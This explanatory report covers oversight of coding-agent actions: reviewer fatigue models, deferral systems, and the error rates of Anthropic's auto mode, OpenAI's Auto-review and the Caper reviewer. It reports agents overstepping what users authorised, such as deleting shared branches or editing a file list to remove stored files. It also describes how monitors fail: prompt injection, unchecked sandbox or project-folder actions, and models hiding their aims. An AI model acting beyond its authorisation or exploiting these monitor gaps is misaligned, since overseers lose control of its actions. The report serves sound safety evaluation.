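Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, applied the idea of a tiring reviewer to the actions of coding agents. The data were 125 actions, such as installing a package or deleting a folder, with hard cases deliberately overrepresented. Turan labelled 42 of them as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. Fixed rules and an AI model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100, and the system escalated every action that scored above a threshold.

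With a perfect reviewer, the cheapest policy was to escalate almost everything, because Turan set the cost of letting through an action from the "block" group at 50 times that of a false alarm. The simulation then replaced the perfect reviewer with one whose reliability r falls after a certain number of reviews:

r = the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far − capacity)

The reviewer's reliability stays at 1, meaning they catch every dangerous action, until the number of reviews exceeds their capacity. With a capacity of 25, they catch half of the dangerous actions around the 50th review and a fifth from the 65th onwards.

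| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, the system let through the fewest dangerous actions when it escalated 64 percent of all actions. It missed 42 percent of the dangerous ones, compared with 57 percent when it escalated everything. The software wrongly allowed more actions when fewer were escalated, and the reviewer wore out when more were. An attacker can also exhaust reviewers on purpose, which is another reason not to escalate routine actions.

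Turan assumed this fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, and states that the existence of a best point below full escalation follows from that assumption. The study therefore shows what would happen if reviewers tired in this way, and a different curve would move the best point. The curve overestimates fresh reviewers, because it assumes they catch everything, and may underestimate them later, because it leaves out breaks and recovery.

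The best policy also exceeded the reviewer's capacity. It escalated 64 percent of 125 actions, which is 80 reviews, more than three times the capacity of 25, and by the end the reviewer was catching only a fifth of the danger. Escalating that many was still worthwhile because the software could only allow an action or escalate it. In the method of Kaza and colleagues, software can also refuse an action by itself. Adding that option to Turan's system would probably let less danger through and lower the best share to escalate, but it would also cause more false alarms.

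The simulation also needs a correct label for every action, and Turan tested how far raters would agree on one. The raters were three AI personas, which Turan had set up to be cautious, pragmatic or strict about compliance. They labelled the same 125 actions, and their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One rater called 87 actions safe and another only 45. Their disagreement partly reflects their instructions, so it can't show how much human reviewers would disagree. If people differ this much, a team has to settle which actions count as dangerous before it can measure anyone's miss rate or calculate an index.

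### Deferring to someone who gets tired

The referral index works on a batch of actions waiting at once. Approval requests often arrive one at a time, so a system has to decide whether to use the reviewer's attention now or save it for something harder later. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for this problem called FALCON. Its decision on each new case depends on the case itself and how many cases the person has already handled in the session. The researchers trained it by trial and error on simulated sessions, rewarding correct answers and penalising it for using the person more or less than a set budget.

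The simulated people's accuracy rose to an early peak as they warmed up, then fell along an S-shaped curve to a floor as they tired. Only cases sent to the person added to fatigue, and every case was equally tiring. The researchers compared FALCON with four methods that assume constant human accuracy. The table shows results for sorting photographs into 100 categories, after training on each pattern of fatigue. The scores are roughly the average accuracy, in percent, across all ways of dividing the work between person and software.

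| Simulated person | FALCON | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Stays accurate throughout | 79.6 | 78.8 |
| Tires at a normal rate | 76.9 | 73.1 |
| Tires rapidly | 72.4 | 67.4 |

The benefit was less than one point when the person stayed accurate and five points when the person's accuracy fell from above 90 percent to below 50 within 80 cases. The researchers also simulated a decline based on a study of mammogram readers, whose correct recalls fell from 78 to 66 percent over 100 consecutive readings. FALCON again did better than the other methods, but the answers were still simulated, and the images were different from those in the mammogram study. How much a team would gain therefore depends on how steeply its own reviewers' accuracy declines, which it would have to measure first.

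*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes a system that learns from past sessions how a person's accuracy changes over time, without assuming a particular curve. The system also tracks whether the person's recent answers were right. Some evidence suggests that such changes can be large. The paper cites a study of 197 radiologists in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from about 83 percent in the early morning to 72 percent in the late morning. A system that looks only for missed dangers would overlook this rise in false alarms.

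The researchers tested their method partly on 200 real answers from each of three people who had labelled small photographs. Compared with a method that ignored time, it raised the joint accuracy of person and software by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points. The smallest gain could be due to chance. The answers were recorded beforehand, so the test did not capture how people would react to being given more or fewer pictures.

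Most of the benefit came from knowing the usual pattern. In simulations based on the same three people, withholding all information about whether their recent answers were right lowered performance by at most 0.36 points. The information helped more when someone had an unexpectedly bad spell, but even then it added at most 0.58 points. Teams that review AI actions rarely learn whether an approval was right, but they might still get most of the benefit from a schedule based on the usual course of a shift, with planted test requests to detect unusual days.

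A system that tracks people's recent answers learns about each person only from the cases it sends them. If it rates someone as unreliable and stops sending them cases, it can't detect when they have recovered, which is a problem for any handoff. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring to the person to check. They also warn that an employer could use the same records to monitor individual workers, and recommend using the records only for decisions about deferral.

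### Sharing actions among several reviewers

With a team of reviewers, the system must also choose who gets each action. If one person is better than everyone else at every kind of case, a rule that assigns cases one by one will send that person everything. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) prevent this by limiting how many cases each person gets. Their method, DeCCaF, first estimates how likely each person is to be right about each case, giving more weight to more serious errors. It then assigns the whole batch at once, aiming for the best expected result within everyone's limits. The best reviewer gets the cases where their advantage is greatest, and the others get the rest.

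The team can change the limits every day without retraining the system, for example when someone is on holiday. The method also needs only one person's past answer for each case, whereas earlier methods needed answers from every team member, which companies seldom have on record.

The researchers tested DeCCaF on bank account applications, about 1 percent of them fraudulent, with teams of nine simulated fraud analysts. On average, it reduced the cost of errors by 8.4 percent compared with other methods. The researchers gave the software only about a tenth of the cases to make it easier to compare how well each method used the analysts. In practice, software would take many more, so the reduction could be quite different.

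The simulated analysts made errors at the same rate whether they had one case or a full day's work. A caseload limit protects reviewers from overload only if it is set at the right level. With the measured rates that Kaza and colleagues use, DeCCaF could make each person's expected accuracy depend on the number of cases assigned, but the assignment problem would then be harder to solve.

Alves and colleagues also advise against the common practice of training the software to specialise in the cases it will keep, without penalising it for errors on cases that people usually handle. This can improve results while the people are available, but if they become unavailable, the software has to decide the cases it is worst at. A company that expects to hand over more of its checking when reviewers are overloaded should therefore train and test the software on every kind of action, including those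 that people normally decide.

### Queues, and what the software fails to learn

Overload can do damage even if it doesn't make reviewers less accurate. In Lykouris and Weng's model, reviewers are always right, but posts have to wait for them. Software first decides whether to keep or remove a post, and that decision stands until a person reviews the post. A harmful post that the software keeps can collect views while it waits. Facebook reported about 60 billion posts a month and 15,000 reviewers in 2023.

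Their rule for sending a post to review takes account of the queue:

send if weight × expected loss per hour from the software's decision × hours the post stays relevant ≥ number of similar posts waiting

The left side is the benefit of a human check, adjusted by a weight that the platform sets. The right side represents the delay that reviewing the post would cause to others. Suppose the weight is 1 and the software's decision has an expected loss of 0.3 an hour for 24 hours. The benefit is then 7.2, so the system sends the post to human review if seven or fewer similar posts are waiting. The benefit required for review rises as the queue grows and falls as reviewers catch up.

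The expected loss is also a better guide than the average harm, which a simple threshold uses. Two kinds of post can have the same average harm when posts of one kind are all mildly harmful and the other kind mixes harmless posts with very harmful ones. Software can decide the first kind alone with little risk, but a person is useful for telling the mixed posts apart.

Lykouris and Weng simulated a platform with too few reviewers. About 0.6 posts arrived in each period, and reviewers could handle 0.38 on average, with staffing falling sharply for a fifth of the time. Losses under the new rule stayed close to those of an idealised benchmark. Five rules that ignored the queue did much worse, including one that was given the arrival rates and staffing levels for every period. The simulation suggests that a system should monitor the actual backlog even with a good forecast of demand.

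For AI agents, the formula would need to measure loss differently depending on whether the agent waits for approval before acting. If it waits, the loss is the work it doesn't do in that time. If it acts before review, its action is closer to a post that stays online while it awaits review.

When the software learns from reviewers' decisions, each decision provides feedback on whether the software's first guess was right. A long queue also delays this feedback, and posts that never reach a person provide none, so the software may keep making the same mistake.

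The researchers show this with two kinds of post. One was harmful half of the time and stayed relevant for a long time, so a human check was very valuable. The other was harmful 95 percent of the time but stayed relevant for only a tenth as long. When the learning rule counted only the benefit for the current post, the queue for the first kind was always longer and took all the reviewers' time. People reviewed none of the second kind in 100,000 periods, so the software never learned that nearly all of those posts were harmful.

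Their remedy is to send some posts to people mainly so that the software can learn from the reviews. If the software is still unsure whether a kind of post is usually harmful, one such post at a time can go to the front of the queue. In the simulation, the software then identified the harmful kind early. A team reviewing AI actions could similarly reserve a few reviews an hour for types of action that people have rarely checked.

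Training an automated reviewer on human decisions only works if those decisions are good. Lykouris and Weng assume that reviewers never make mistakes, but a tired reviewer who approves by habit would teach the software that dangerous actions are safe. A company should prefer decisions that people had enough time to make, and leave out those from periods of overload.

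## How automated reviewers decide and how often they err

Anthropic and OpenAI have published error rates for the automated reviewers in their coding agents, and outside researchers have tested Anthropic's reviewer. Miss rates range from under 1 percent to 81 percent, mainly because the tests used very different kinds of actions.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic introduced auto mode, the automated reviewer in Claude Code, in March 2026. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. In the original design, as Anthropic describes it, an action passes through up to four steps:

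1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file or searching for text, run at once. So do actions that a narrow user rule allows. Auto mode sets aside very broad rules, such as one that allows every Python command, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the check.
2. File edits inside the project folder also run at once. Checking them would slow down routine coding, and users can review them later through version control.
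3. Everything else goes to a classifier, including shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project. A fast filter gives a single yes-or-no answer without any written reasoning, under an instruction to block when in doubt.
4. If the filter flags the action, the classifier looks at the same information again and reasons step by step before it decides.

Most actions pass the filter, so the slower stage runs only occasionally. After a block, the session continues, and the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. A person has to step in only after repeated blocks.

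The classifier has more than twenty default rules about what to block. They cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing safeguards on shared systems. By default it trusts only the code repository the user is working in, but a company can add its own servers and services. The rules apply to an action's real effect, so if the agent runs a script it wrote, the classifier has to evaluate the script.

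The rules also treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (outdated parallel versions of the code), and the agent began deleting branches on the shared server. Auto mode should block this, since the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

### What the classifier reads

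The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's exact commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic withholds the explanations because an agent could use them to argue for a bad action, for example by writing that the user had implicitly approved it. It withholds tool output because files and web pages can contain hidden instructions meant to take over the agent (prompt injection). A separate program scans that output before the agent reads it and adds a warning if the text looks like an attack.

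Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other combinations of inputs. It did worse on a set of real dangerous actions when it could read the agent's messages and the tool output. It missed the fewest dangerous actions when it received only the commands, but it also blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

Without the output, the classifier can't tell where a detail came from. If the agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the name up or made it up. Anthropic has since given the classifier some facts about the situation, such as whether code is about to go to a public repository and whether a command would discard unsaved changes. These facts help with some mistakes without exposing the classifier to the agent's arguments.

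Delegation creates another gap because when an agent passes part of its task to a second agent, the instruction looks like a user request in the second agent's session, so everything in it seems authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over. It checks the second agent's actions again when the results come back, in case something that agent read misdirected it.

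### Auto mode's error rates

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions, which included 52 real dangerous ones. In these "overeager" actions, the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised.

| Test set | Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 actions by agents of Anthropic employees | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
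| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage can only release actions that the filter has flagged, so it lowers the false alarm rate and raises the miss rate. A miss rate of 17 percent is 9 of the 52 cases, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 percent. The 6.6 percent figure doesn't match any whole number of cases (3 would be 5.8 percent and 4 would be 7.7 percent), so it may be an average over several runs.

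The real miss rate may also be higher. The 52 cases come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so they exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the filter and choose what the classifier reads, and a system usually does better on cases that shaped its design than on new ones.

Suppose agents take 10,000 actions, 20 of them dangerous, and Anthropic's rates apply.

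| | Harmless | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Actions proposed | 9,980 | 20 |
| Fast filter flags | 848 | 18.7 |
| Reasoning stage still blocks | 40 | 16.6 |
| Actions that run | 9,940 | 3.4 |

Auto mode would block about 57 actions, and 29 percent of those blocks would be correct. The filter alone would block 867, and only 2 percent of those blocks would be correct. Adding the reasoning stage therefore allows about 808 more harmless actions and two more dangerous ones. That is worthwhile unless a missed dangerous action does more than about 390 times as much harm as a needless block. Deleting a production database probably does more harm than that, so a company might reasonably rely on the filter alone for a few kinds of command.

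Because the miss rate is uncertain, between two and six of the 20 dangerous actions would run. If people instead checked every action and performed like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, about 17 would run.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (pull request), the classifier took this as consent to overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix that prevented enough of these misses to justify the other errors it caused. People may have an advantage here, because the user who gave the instruction knows what it meant.

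Anthropic recommends that people keep reviewing high-stakes changes to production systems. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes some of its customers doing this. An engineer at the software company Gusto checks every step by hand when a session touches production infrastructure, and a manager at Garner Health has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

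Gusto also found a block in roughly 10 percent of its sessions, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is effective. This evidence is weak because, at a false alarm rate of 0.4 percent, about 10 percent of sessions with 26 actions would contain a block even if every action were harmless.

In adversarial testing by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, auto mode's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened the classifier.

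### Requests with an unclear scope

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether auto mode blocks actions the user had not authorized. They wrote 128 requests to delete old branches, cancel jobs, restart services or remove stored files. Many of the requests were vague, and the items the agent was allowed to touch were next to similar ones it had to leave alone. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond the request. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142, a miss rate of 81 percent.

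Fifty-one of the misses were file edits inside the project folder, which auto mode never checks. For example, when the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored files, it edited the file that listed them. The researchers had put these lists in the project folder, and in many real systems editing such a list wouldn't delete anything, so the test probably overstates how often this matters. But it shows that exempting file edits is safe only if the project folder contains nothing that controls a live system.

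The classifier did judge the other 91 unsafe actions and blocked 27 of them (30 percent). It also blocked 22 of the 69 safe actions it judged (32 percent), so overall, whether it blocked an action had almost no relation to whether the action was safe. It did somewhat better on job cancellations, where it blocked half of the unsafe actions and about a third of the safe ones.

Auto mode was stricter when a request concerned production systems or other shared resources. It blocked 25 percent of unsafe actions there, compared with 12 percent elsewhere, but its false alarm rate rose from 9 to 35 percent. This looks more like a lower threshold for blocking than a better understanding of what the user had authorised.

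Ji and colleagues caution that their 81 percent isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17 percent, because they chose cases at the edge of what the user had allowed. An AI model also decided which actions counted as unsafe, although a person who rechecked 50 of them agreed on 44. The experiment dates from April 2026, before Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings. Still, the two results together suggest that auto mode does well when an action is plainly dangerous and badly when the danger depends on exactly which items the user meant.

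### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions is the closest thing to a test of auto mode in ordinary use. It found serious unrequested harm in 6.3 percent of the manual sessions and 2.4 percent of the automatic ones. Harm counted as serious if the grading model scored it at least 7 out of 10; deleting rows from a production database is one example. Auto mode also had the lower share at every other severity level tested. All the sessions came from accounts that allow Anthropic to use their data.

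These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode. If 63 sessions in each mode had ended in serious harm, and the safety systems had flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 automatic ones, the shares would be 6.3 and 2.4 percent. Automatic sessions could be flagged more often if, for example, an attempt that auto mode had blocked looked alarming enough to get a session flagged. Anthropic has not published the number of flagged sessions or the total number of sessions in each mode, either of which would help show whether this happened. Both groups also leave out harm that the safety systems missed.

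Some of the bias may work against auto mode. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. If automatic sessions contain more work, each has more chances to go wrong, and the comparison would understate auto mode's advantage per action. The result is encouraging, but it can't show how much harm auto mode prevents.

### Auto-review in Codex

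OpenAI's coding agent Codex runs inside a sandbox, and its automated reviewer judges only requests to go beyond the sandbox's limits. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

| Outcome | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
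| Refused, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Refused, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

The sandbox therefore removed 93 percent of the possible interruptions, and the automated reviewer removed nearly all the rest. At this rate, the 40 agents in the earlier example, each taking 300 actions an hour, would send people about four requests an hour, few enough for one person to study without rushing. Safety then depends mostly on whether the 713 approvals were correct.

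The reviewer is a separate Codex agent, which ran on GPT-5.4 with a low level of reasoning when OpenAI published these figures. According to OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, it receives the user's messages, the agent's visible messages, and the relevant tool calls with their output. It can also make read-only checks, though it rarely does. OpenAI's choice is nearly the opposite of Anthropic's. Its reviewer can check where a job name came from, but a persuasive agent or a malicious web page has more opportunity to mislead it. Both companies withhold the agent's private reasoning from the reviewer.

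The reviewer approved 99.1 percent of the requests that OpenAI's own staff had approved. The other 0.9 percent is only a rough estimate of its false alarm rate, because people approve some requests they should refuse.

The reviewer missed 9.7 percent of invented overeager actions. Auto mode missed 17 percent of real ones, but this doesn't show that the reviewer is better, since invented cases may be easier to catch. Miss rates also depend on what counts as dangerous. Auto-review missed 0.7 percent of attacks through hidden instructions when the test covered running remote code, stealing secrets and uploading data. The rate rose to 9.8 percent when OpenAI included destructive deletions and data tampering, though OpenAI considers most of the additional misses too minor to block.

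Auto-review never judges what the agent does inside the sandbox, a gap similar to auto mode's exemption for file edits. Trębacz and colleagues add that it does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its aims. Such a model could write a harmless-looking request or do its damage inside the sandbox.

### Judging a command by its effects

Both companies' reviewers decide before the command runs, mainly from its text, but the same text can have very different effects. For example, "make clean" normally deletes files that the computer can regenerate, but a project can define it to delete the source code as well.

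In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe Caper, a reviewer they built that runs a command first and then judges the result. Caper saves a copy of the agent's isolated workspace, runs the command in the original with the network disabled, and records the changed files, attempted connections and any passwords or keys the command read in a short report. An AI model compares the report with the user's request. If the model approves, the changes stay and the agent receives the output. If it refuses, Caper restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

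The researchers tested Caper on SABER, a set of 682 coding tasks that can go wrong in a realistic project. They also wrote 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file, each with a safe twin that has the same request and command but a harmless tool. The table gives the share of tasks that ended in harm and the share of safe twins that each reviewer blocked.

| Reviewer | Harm in SABER | Harm in hidden-damage tasks | Safe twins blocked |
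|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper in the researchers' own setup | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The fairest comparison is between the two middle rows, which used the same product and the same models. On SABER, Caper's advantage is moderate, and the margins of error overlap slightly. On the hidden-damage tasks its advantage is very large, but the researchers designed those tasks around a danger that the command's text doesn't reveal. Auto mode blocked the harmful command in 3.9 percent of the dangerous tasks and the matching command in the same share of the safe twins, so it could not tell them apart. The test used an OpenAI model as the classifier and GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent, so the figures don't measure auto mode as Anthropic ships it.

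A further test separated the value of the report from that of the model reading it. Without the report, Caper's model let harm through in 17.6 percent of the hidden-damage tasks and blocked 61.8 percent of the safe twins. With the report, those figures fell to 7.8 and 1.0 percent. Having a model predict the effects by reading the files involved reduced harm to 3.9 percent but still blocked 61.8 percent of the twins. A weaker model blocked far fewer twins with the report than without it, but the rate at which it let harm through rose from 25.5 to 33.3 percent. Observing the effects therefore mainly helps the reviewer stop blocking harmless commands out of suspicion, and recognising harm still takes a capable model.

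Caper's isolated workspace adds about half a second to an approved command, and the report adds little to the cost of running the model. The greater limitation is that Caper can undo only what happens inside the workspace. It can report that a command attempted a connection, but it can't try out an email, a payment or a change to a remote database and then take it back. Such actions are often irreversible and the ones that most need a check. A malicious program could also detect that it is running in a test and wait until later to do damage.

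### Whether similar models share blind spots

The main objection to automated review is that a model checking a similar model may make the same mistakes. An agent that proposes a dangerous command has often judged it to be acceptable. A reviewer with similar training may accept it for the same reason, and would then miss a larger share of the agent's real mistakes than of dangerous commands that a researcher wrote. Anthropic and OpenAI both take this risk, because each uses its own models to check its agents.

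Research on exam-style questions supports the objection. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make more similar errors when they are accurate or come from the same developer. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. If each question had three wrong answers, random choice would produce 33 percent agreement. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as models become more capable, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of this. If the trend continues, better reviewers will miss fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those they miss will be mistakes that the agent also makes.

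Evidence that models choose the same wrong answers in an exam doesn't establish that they would approve the same dangerous command. Studies of models that check work suggest that some of their errors come from the conversation rather than from the model. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate actions either in the conversation that had produced them or in a new one. Models rated the same action as safer or more correct in the original conversation, and in one setting they were five times as likely to approve code that had followed a malicious instruction. A model's ratings separated correct from incorrect code almost perfectly in a new conversation, but less well in the conversation where it had written the code.

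Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect. This favors auto mode and Auto-review, which judge actions in a separate conversation. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) similarly reports that models failed, on average, to correct 64.5 percent of errors in their own output that they could correct when the same errors came from outside.

Neither result shows that a fresh copy of the same model is as good as a different one. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared the two on 30 pieces of code and writing by Claude Opus 4.6 that contained 150 planted errors. Two fresh reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7 percent. Part of the reason is that the two models found somewhat different errors. The two Opus reviews overlapped on 52 percent of the errors that either one found, compared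 with 41 percent for the mixed pair.

However, the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. A small, cheap model from another developer did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. Song lacked the raw output for the same-model reviews and excluded one set of doubtful origin, so the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain.

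*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on 116 programming problems. One model wrote a program, and a reviewer returned either the original or a corrected version.

| Writer | No review | Claude Opus 4.7 reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% correct | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% correct | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 made Claude's programs worse by replacing ones that worked. If a difference between reviewer and author mattered most, GPT-5.5 should have improved those programs more than Claude did. GPT-5.5 also improved its own programs a great deal, which would be hard to explain if a model missed most of its own errors. An automated reviewer of agent actions doesn't rewrite anything, so its nearest equivalent to replacing a working program is a false alarm.

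Reviewers can also miss the same harm because they all receive the same incomplete information. Wu and colleagues tested five reviewers, running on several models, that judged commands without observing their effects. All five let harm through in at least 62 percent of the hidden-damage tasks. Changing the model doesn't help if the danger is in a file that the reviewer never reads.

A company that worries about shared blind spots should therefore start by running the reviewer in a separate conversation, using a strong model, and giving it better evidence about what the command does. Adding a reviewer from another developer may help further, but none of these studies compared same-developer and different-developer reviewers on an agent's own dangerous actions. Anthropic or OpenAI could make that comparison by running both kinds of reviewer on the same real cases and counting the cases that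 both miss.

### YouTube's handoff in 2020

YouTube handed more of its video review to software after it began sending reviewers home in March 2020 because of the pandemic, which left it with far less review capacity. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes the tradeoff. The company could have removed only what its remaining reviewers had time to check, but that would have left more harmful videos online. It chose instead to let software remove more videos without human review and accepted that some would be harmless.

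Normally, software flagged possible violations and people cleared the false alarms, which amounted to millions of videos each quarter. These reviewers did much the same job as the reasoning stage in auto mode. Without them, removals and mistakes both rose. The removals in the table are from Tubefilter (2020), and the 325,000 appeals figure is from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*. YouTube gives the share of appeals that succeeded and reports that the number of appeals doubled. The other figures are approximate and calculated from these.

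| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | about 160,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | about 40,000 | about 160,000 |
| Reinstated, as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstated, as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* gives 5.6 million removals for the first quarter, which hardly changes the comparison. Known mistakes roughly quadrupled while removals about doubled. People with a good case are more likely to appeal, so the 50 percent success rate among appeals can't be applied to all removals. The 1.4 percent of removals that were reversed is probably too low as an error rate, because fewer than 3 percent of removals were appealed. Google's *Transparency Report* says that a quarter's reinstatements can include videos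 removed in an earlier quarter, so the shares are approximate. In a later quarter, 15 percent of appeals succeeded.

To prepare for these errors, YouTube assigned extra staff to appeals. It also stopped issuing strikes (formal penalties against an account) for videos that no person had reviewed, unless it was very confident of the violation. It accepted the most wrongful removals where it thought a missed violation would do the most harm, and removals for suspected violent extremism or danger to children more than tripled.

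These figures count harmless videos that the software removed, not harmful ones that it missed. Wrong removals came to light because uploaders had a reason to complain, and YouTube could then restore the videos. When an automated reviewer wrongly approves an agent's action, nobody appeals, and the damage may be impossible to undo.

By September 2020, Tubefilter reported, YouTube was bringing more of its human reviewers back.

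## Who makes the switch and how control returns to people

YouTube's managers decided when software took over the review of videos and when people came back. A system that moves control within minutes needs a rule for whether the person or the software decides when to switch. Inagaki considers this one of the most crucial issues in adaptive automation. Automation that takes control by itself conflicts with a common principle of cockpit design, that the human must remain the final authority over the machine. Inagaki argues that qualitative discussion can't settle the matter and calls for models and experiments.

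### The case for letting the system switch

An overloaded person may be too busy to ask for help, because doing so means noticing the overload, choosing what to give up and operating the switch.

People sometimes don't know that they need help. In 1995, a Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia, after its pilots responded at once to a warning that they were about to hit the ground. They tried to climb but forgot to retract the speed brakes they had extended to descend. Inagaki argues that automation could have prevented the crash by retracting the brakes when the pilots applied full thrust, since hardly anyone would want full thrust and speed brakes together.

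Another of Inagaki's examples is an engine failure during takeoff. The pilot has only moments to decide whether to abort or continue, because above a certain speed the aircraft can no longer stop on the runway. Using a probability model of this decision, Inagaki concluded that authority should pass between the pilot and the automation as circumstances change.

A simplified calculation shows why time matters so much. Let q be the chance that the person decides too late, L the cost of a late decision and C the cost of a wrong one. The person is wrong with probability h and the system with probability s:

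cost if the person decides = q × L + (1 − q) × h × C

cost if the system decides = s × C

Suppose the person is wrong 5 percent of the time and the system 10 percent, and a late decision does as much harm as a wrong one. The system should then decide whenever the person would be late more than about 5 percent of the time. If a late decision does only a hundredth as much harm as a wrong one, the person should always decide.

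Most approval requests resemble the second case, so Inagaki's argument is much weaker for a reviewer than for a pilot. The point about not noticing still applies, though. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, people who had missed a defect were mostly confident in their checking, so a reviewer who has begun to miss things may see no reason to hand the review to automation.

### The case for letting the person switch

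When people make the switch themselves, they know when and why it happened and can plan around it. Gloria Calhoun, a US Air Force researcher, argued in *Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation* (2022) that designers should give more attention to systems that let people make the switch.

Kidwell, Calhoun and colleagues compared the two approaches in 2012 with people who supervised several simulated unmanned vehicles. In one condition, the participants set the level of automation themselves, and in the other, the system changed it according to their performance. People who made the switch themselves were better at detecting changes and more confident in their decisions, but they also had a higher workload, so the result partly supports each side of the dispute.

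In *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999) considered it necessary for automation to have the authority to make decisions in emergencies, but thought it far from obvious that people would accept this.

In designs between these two positions, the system proposes a switch and the person confirms or vetoes it. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Hurter and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant with three modes. In the first, it only monitors and informs. In the second, it recommends an action and waits for the controller to confirm. In the third, it starts the action and notifies the controller, who can veto it. The assistant handles only routine support tasks, and keeping aircraft apart remains the controller's job. The researchers refined the design in workshops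 with expert controllers, but they don't measure its effect on performance in this paper.

Asking an overloaded reviewer to confirm the switch gives them one more request to answer. If the switch happens unless they veto it, they only have to act when they disagree, but their silence counts as consent, and they may be silent because they haven't looked.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a command that would delete a critical location, such as the user's whole home directory, by default triggers a terminal prompt instead of going to the classifier. According to Anthropic, the prompt shows a two-minute countdown, and Claude Code treats no answer as a refusal. Pressing any key stops the countdown. After three unanswered prompts, Claude Code refuses further commands of this kind immediately, until the user sends a new message. The agent can keep working on other things, so the reviewer's absence does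 little to delay its work.

### Patriot batteries in 2003

The Patriot is an American air defence system that can fire with an operator's approval or, in automatic mode, without it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

The first was a British Tornado, on 23 March. The UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar. The crew had about a minute to decide and limited contact with headquarters. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and they fired. A person made the final decision, but had little to base it on except the system's mistaken classification.

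On 2 April, a battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that the battery was in automatic mode with its launchers on standby. When a false missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to the ready position to prepare for an attack. In automatic mode, that order made the system fire, so the officer had authorised an engagement without meaning to.

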